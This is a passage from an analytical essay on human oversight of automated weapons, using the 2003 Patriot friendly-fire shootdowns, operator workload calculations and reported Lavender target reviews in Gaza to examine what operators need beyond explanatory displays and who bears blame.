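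A system's track record is a good basis for deciding whether to use it, but an operator also has to judge individual alerts. If the system is right 99 times in 100, its record supports accepting every alert, including the wrong one. To identify the wrong one, the operator needs evidence about that particular case.

To judge a single action, an operator needs evidence about that case. The evidence may be a separate view of the target, such as video showing that a supposed fighter is unarmed. The system's reasons matter most when the operator has no other evidence, as may happen when the target is a symbol on a radar screen at night.

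Operators need to understand some of how an automated system works before an alert, because they can't learn this from a brief on-screen explanation in the last minute. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on air defence, much of it as a US Army psychologist. He writes that to intervene well, operators often need deep knowledge of the system, including how its algorithms determine its actions.

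### What an operator needs besides a display

The premise that transparency supplies understanding is the weakest of the three. An explanation may be unfaithful, and in experiments fuller displays have sometimes made people more inclined to agree with bad advice. Even an operator who does understand the machine needs several other things before that understanding can change what happens:

- Time to look at the case, think about it and act before the machine does.
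- Information that doesn't come from the same sensor or software, such as a second camera or a call to another unit.
- Authority to stop the action, and a control that works.
- Freedom to refuse, so that an operator who rejects a recommendation in good faith doesn't expect punishment if it turns out to have been right.

An operator's time limits how much explanation they can read. Suppose one operator supervises six drones, and each drone requests permission to attack ten times an hour. The operator also spends 20 minutes of each hour checking fuel, weather and the drones' positions, which leaves 40 minutes for 60 requests, or 40 seconds each. If it takes 15 seconds to look at the picture and 10 to decide and record the decision, the operator has 15 seconds to read an explanation. At a normal reading speed of four words a second, that is enough for 60 words.

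For *n* drones, the number of words is 4 × (2,400 / 10*n* − 25), where 2,400 is the number of seconds available for alerts in an hour.

| Drones | Alerts per hour | Seconds per alert | Seconds left for an explanation | Words the operator can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 80 | 55 | 220 |
| 6 | 60 | 40 | 15 | 60 |
| 9 | 90 | 27 | 2 | 7 |
| 12 | 120 | 20 | None | None |

Going from six drones to nine increases the number of alerts by half but leaves the operator almost no time to read, because looking and deciding still take as long for each alert. With twelve drones, the operator can't even look at every picture properly.

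An explanation of sixty words can give the label, the two or three features behind it and the age of a supporting report. But the operator only has time to read these reasons, not to check them. Opening the report might take another 30 seconds, which would leave less time for the next alert.

The averages also understate the operator's difficulty, because alerts don't arrive at even intervals. If the 60 alerts come at random times and each takes 40 seconds, two in three will arrive while the operator is still busy with an earlier one. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 40 seconds before the operator starts on an alert, so one that needs an answer within a minute will often expire before the operator has finished with it.

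An overloaded operator will lose targets if the drone holds fire until it gets an answer, and will let through unreviewed attacks if the drone attacks unless someone objects. The force could assign fewer drones to each person or have another machine sort the alerts. Wood and Rebera note that a supervising machine would not suffer from fatigue or distraction, but they think it would lack the human ability to notice when a lawful attack would still be wrong. The operator would also have to understand both machines.

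Too few alerts also make it hard for crews to stay attentive. After the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot has two modes. According to Hawley, in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where there are many more objects to confuse with missiles. The automatic mode gave operators few opportunities to influence an engagement.

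The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into how a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both British airmen.

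That minute is longer than the ten seconds Puscas gives for vetoing the computer's solution, but the two figures may refer to different stages of an engagement.

The inquiry found many contributing causes. The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, based on missiles from around the world rather than the known Iraqi threat, and the descending Tornado met those criteria. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

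The crew also lacked information from outside their own system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a nearby battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had not loaded the codes for one type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's other, encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

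After this accident, Patriot units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before the system fired. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own radar, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and shot it down, killing the pilot.

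The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. In Hawley's account, the track was false from the start rather than a misread aircraft. This difference affects what a better display could have achieved.

| Kind of transparency | Tornado | F/A-18 |
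|---|---|---|
| Current state | The symbol gave the crew the system's conclusion, which was wrong | A warning that the batteries were in automatic mode would probably have prevented the order |
| Reasons | "Broad flight profile, no IFF reply, one set of codes missing" might have prompted a second look | Little help: the system would have described the path of a missile that wasn't there |
| Prediction and uncertainty | A warning that the label could soon change would have been a reason to wait | "Readying a launcher will fire it" would probably have prevented the order |
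| Understanding before use | Engineers could have narrowed the criteria to Iraqi missiles | Crews could have practised moving from standby to ready in automatic mode |
| Records for investigators | Could help only later crews | Could help only later crews |

The F/A-18 is the clearer case for transparency during operations. When the director gave the order, he needed to have in front of him the fact that the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or had forgotten. He didn't need to know how the software recognised missiles.

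The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have fired even if their screen had listed the reasons for the system's classification. They believed a missile was about to hit them, they had a minute to act, and their training favoured firing early. The inquiry thought that a better picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. A light in the Tornado's cockpit warning that its identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed might have helped more than any information on the Patriot's screen. Procedures existed for aircraft with a failed IFF, although the written instructions were misleading, and the airmen couldn't follow the procedures without knowing about the fault.

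Crews also needed to know how often a missile alarm was likely to be false. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the campaign and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the Patriot had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. Hawley counts eleven actual engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

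Commanders could have anticipated part of this problem. The Defense Science Board says many training exercises had already exposed the encrypted IFF's poor performance. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the Patriot's software, displays and training to make that possible.

Hawley considers it unreasonable, in many respects, to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably, though he accepts that automatic fire is necessary against a mass missile attack. The Army began teaching crews how to question the system's classifications, but he reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

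Officers' skills had also faded before the war. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that attributed officers' reduced awareness of other air traffic to 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles. A clearer display alone would not have restored those skills.

The Air Force responded to the second accident by withdrawing the Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The decision to fire moved to people who could see more of the airspace, but a ballistic missile often arrives before they can answer. Hawley says this in effect removed the Patriot from combat, though luckily no more missiles came.

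Such accidents still happen. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighters over the Red Sea within about a minute, hitting one and narrowly missing another. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Navy investigators called the incident entirely avoidable. They found that the captain had low situational awareness and that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed.

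### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The Patriot crews had to decide whether to fire before a supposed missile reached them. Israeli officers reviewing suspected militants in Gaza reportedly spent less time on each case, even though they had no such deadline.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* of a system called Lavender, based on accounts from Israeli intelligence officers. According to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), the system marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not require them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said officers usually spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

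Common Dreams quotes a source called B., who said that a person had to spend only a few seconds verifying a target. An unnamed source told the *Guardian* that they spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and contributed nothing but a stamp of approval. The part of Abraham's article that Green Social Thought republished says officers knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

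The IDF, Israel's military, disputes this account. It told the *Guardian* that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) records that the IDF also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

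The reply doesn't directly contradict the reported review times, because it describes what the directives require, while the sources described what officers did. Officers under pressure can ignore a strict directive. Whether Lavender counts as AI also matters less than what the analyst checked before approving an attack. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully assess the claims without access to the systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which is another reason for careful checks.

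If the sources are right, the review could hardly have caught a mistake. Suppose the system marks 100 men, ten of whom have no real connection to an armed group. An officer who checks only that each target is male would approve all 100, even if the check took a minute.

The reviews seem to have been short mainly because of what commanders asked for and how fast they wanted targets. The number of targets doesn't explain it by itself. If "dozens" meant 36 a day, reviewing them for 20 seconds each took 12 minutes in total. Reviewing them for ten minutes each would have taken six hours, a heavy but possible load for an officer with no other duties.

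An explanation of each choice would probably have made little difference under those conditions. An officer can read about 80 words in twenty seconds, but according to the sources, officers didn't have to read anything or look at the evidence that could have contradicted the recommendations. The case can't show that explanations would fail in a force that gave its analysts time and expected them to reject some targets. It does suggest finding out how many recommendations reviewers reject, and how many of those rejections are right, before concluding that they have control.

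### Who takes the blame

A display can also shift blame onto the operator. In the case of the farm lorry, the log shows that the operator saw a heat map and a caption about a gun barrel, then approved the attack after six seconds. An inquiry could conclude that the army had supplied the reasons and the operator had ignored them. But the operator may have had four more alerts waiting and no second camera. The log would not identify the officer who assigned too many drones to one person or the company that supplied the false caption.

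Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible when they lack the relevant kind of control is unfair and may fail in court, since criminal responsibility usually depends on what a person knew, intended and was able to do. A person's signature under an explanation is weak evidence of their knowledge, intent or ability.

The inquiries into the Patriot accidents reached different conclusions about how far individuals were to blame. US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In its summary of the F/A-18 shootdown, Central Command said that soldiers had violated the procedures for readying the launchers, as NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting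 the interceptor after launch.

Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted. The board decided with hindsight that the director had enough evidence to stop the missile, but both crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Army had also shortened training and put less experienced people at the controls after the 1991 Gulf War, despite Hawley's warnings.

Assigning responsibility to commanders avoids some of this unfairness. NDTV reports that the revised US targeting doctrine makes them responsible for the effects of attacks and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. Commanders decide how many drones each operator supervises, so they have more control, which makes blaming them more justified. But like operators, they may have to rely on a supplier's account of how the software works.

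Hepworth and colleagues would hold the whole military unit accountable, and they argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. But that chain doesn't guarantee that anyone in it understood the machine. In the example of the drone that mistakes farm vehicles for tanks, investigators could identify everyone involved and still find nobody who knew both the drone's limits and their own duty to act on them. Wood's proposal to make handlers responsible for opaque systems has a similar problem unless the handlers also have the authority to ground those systems.

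Explanations can also protect operators. If the log preserves the false caption, the operator can show that the system misled them. A fair log also has to record how many alerts were waiting, how much time the operator had, which other sources they could have opened, and what the drone would have done without an answer. Investigators could then show twenty other trained operators the same picture and caption and give them the same time to decide. If most of them also approve the attack on the lorry, the inquiry should turn to the people who designed the display and set the workload.
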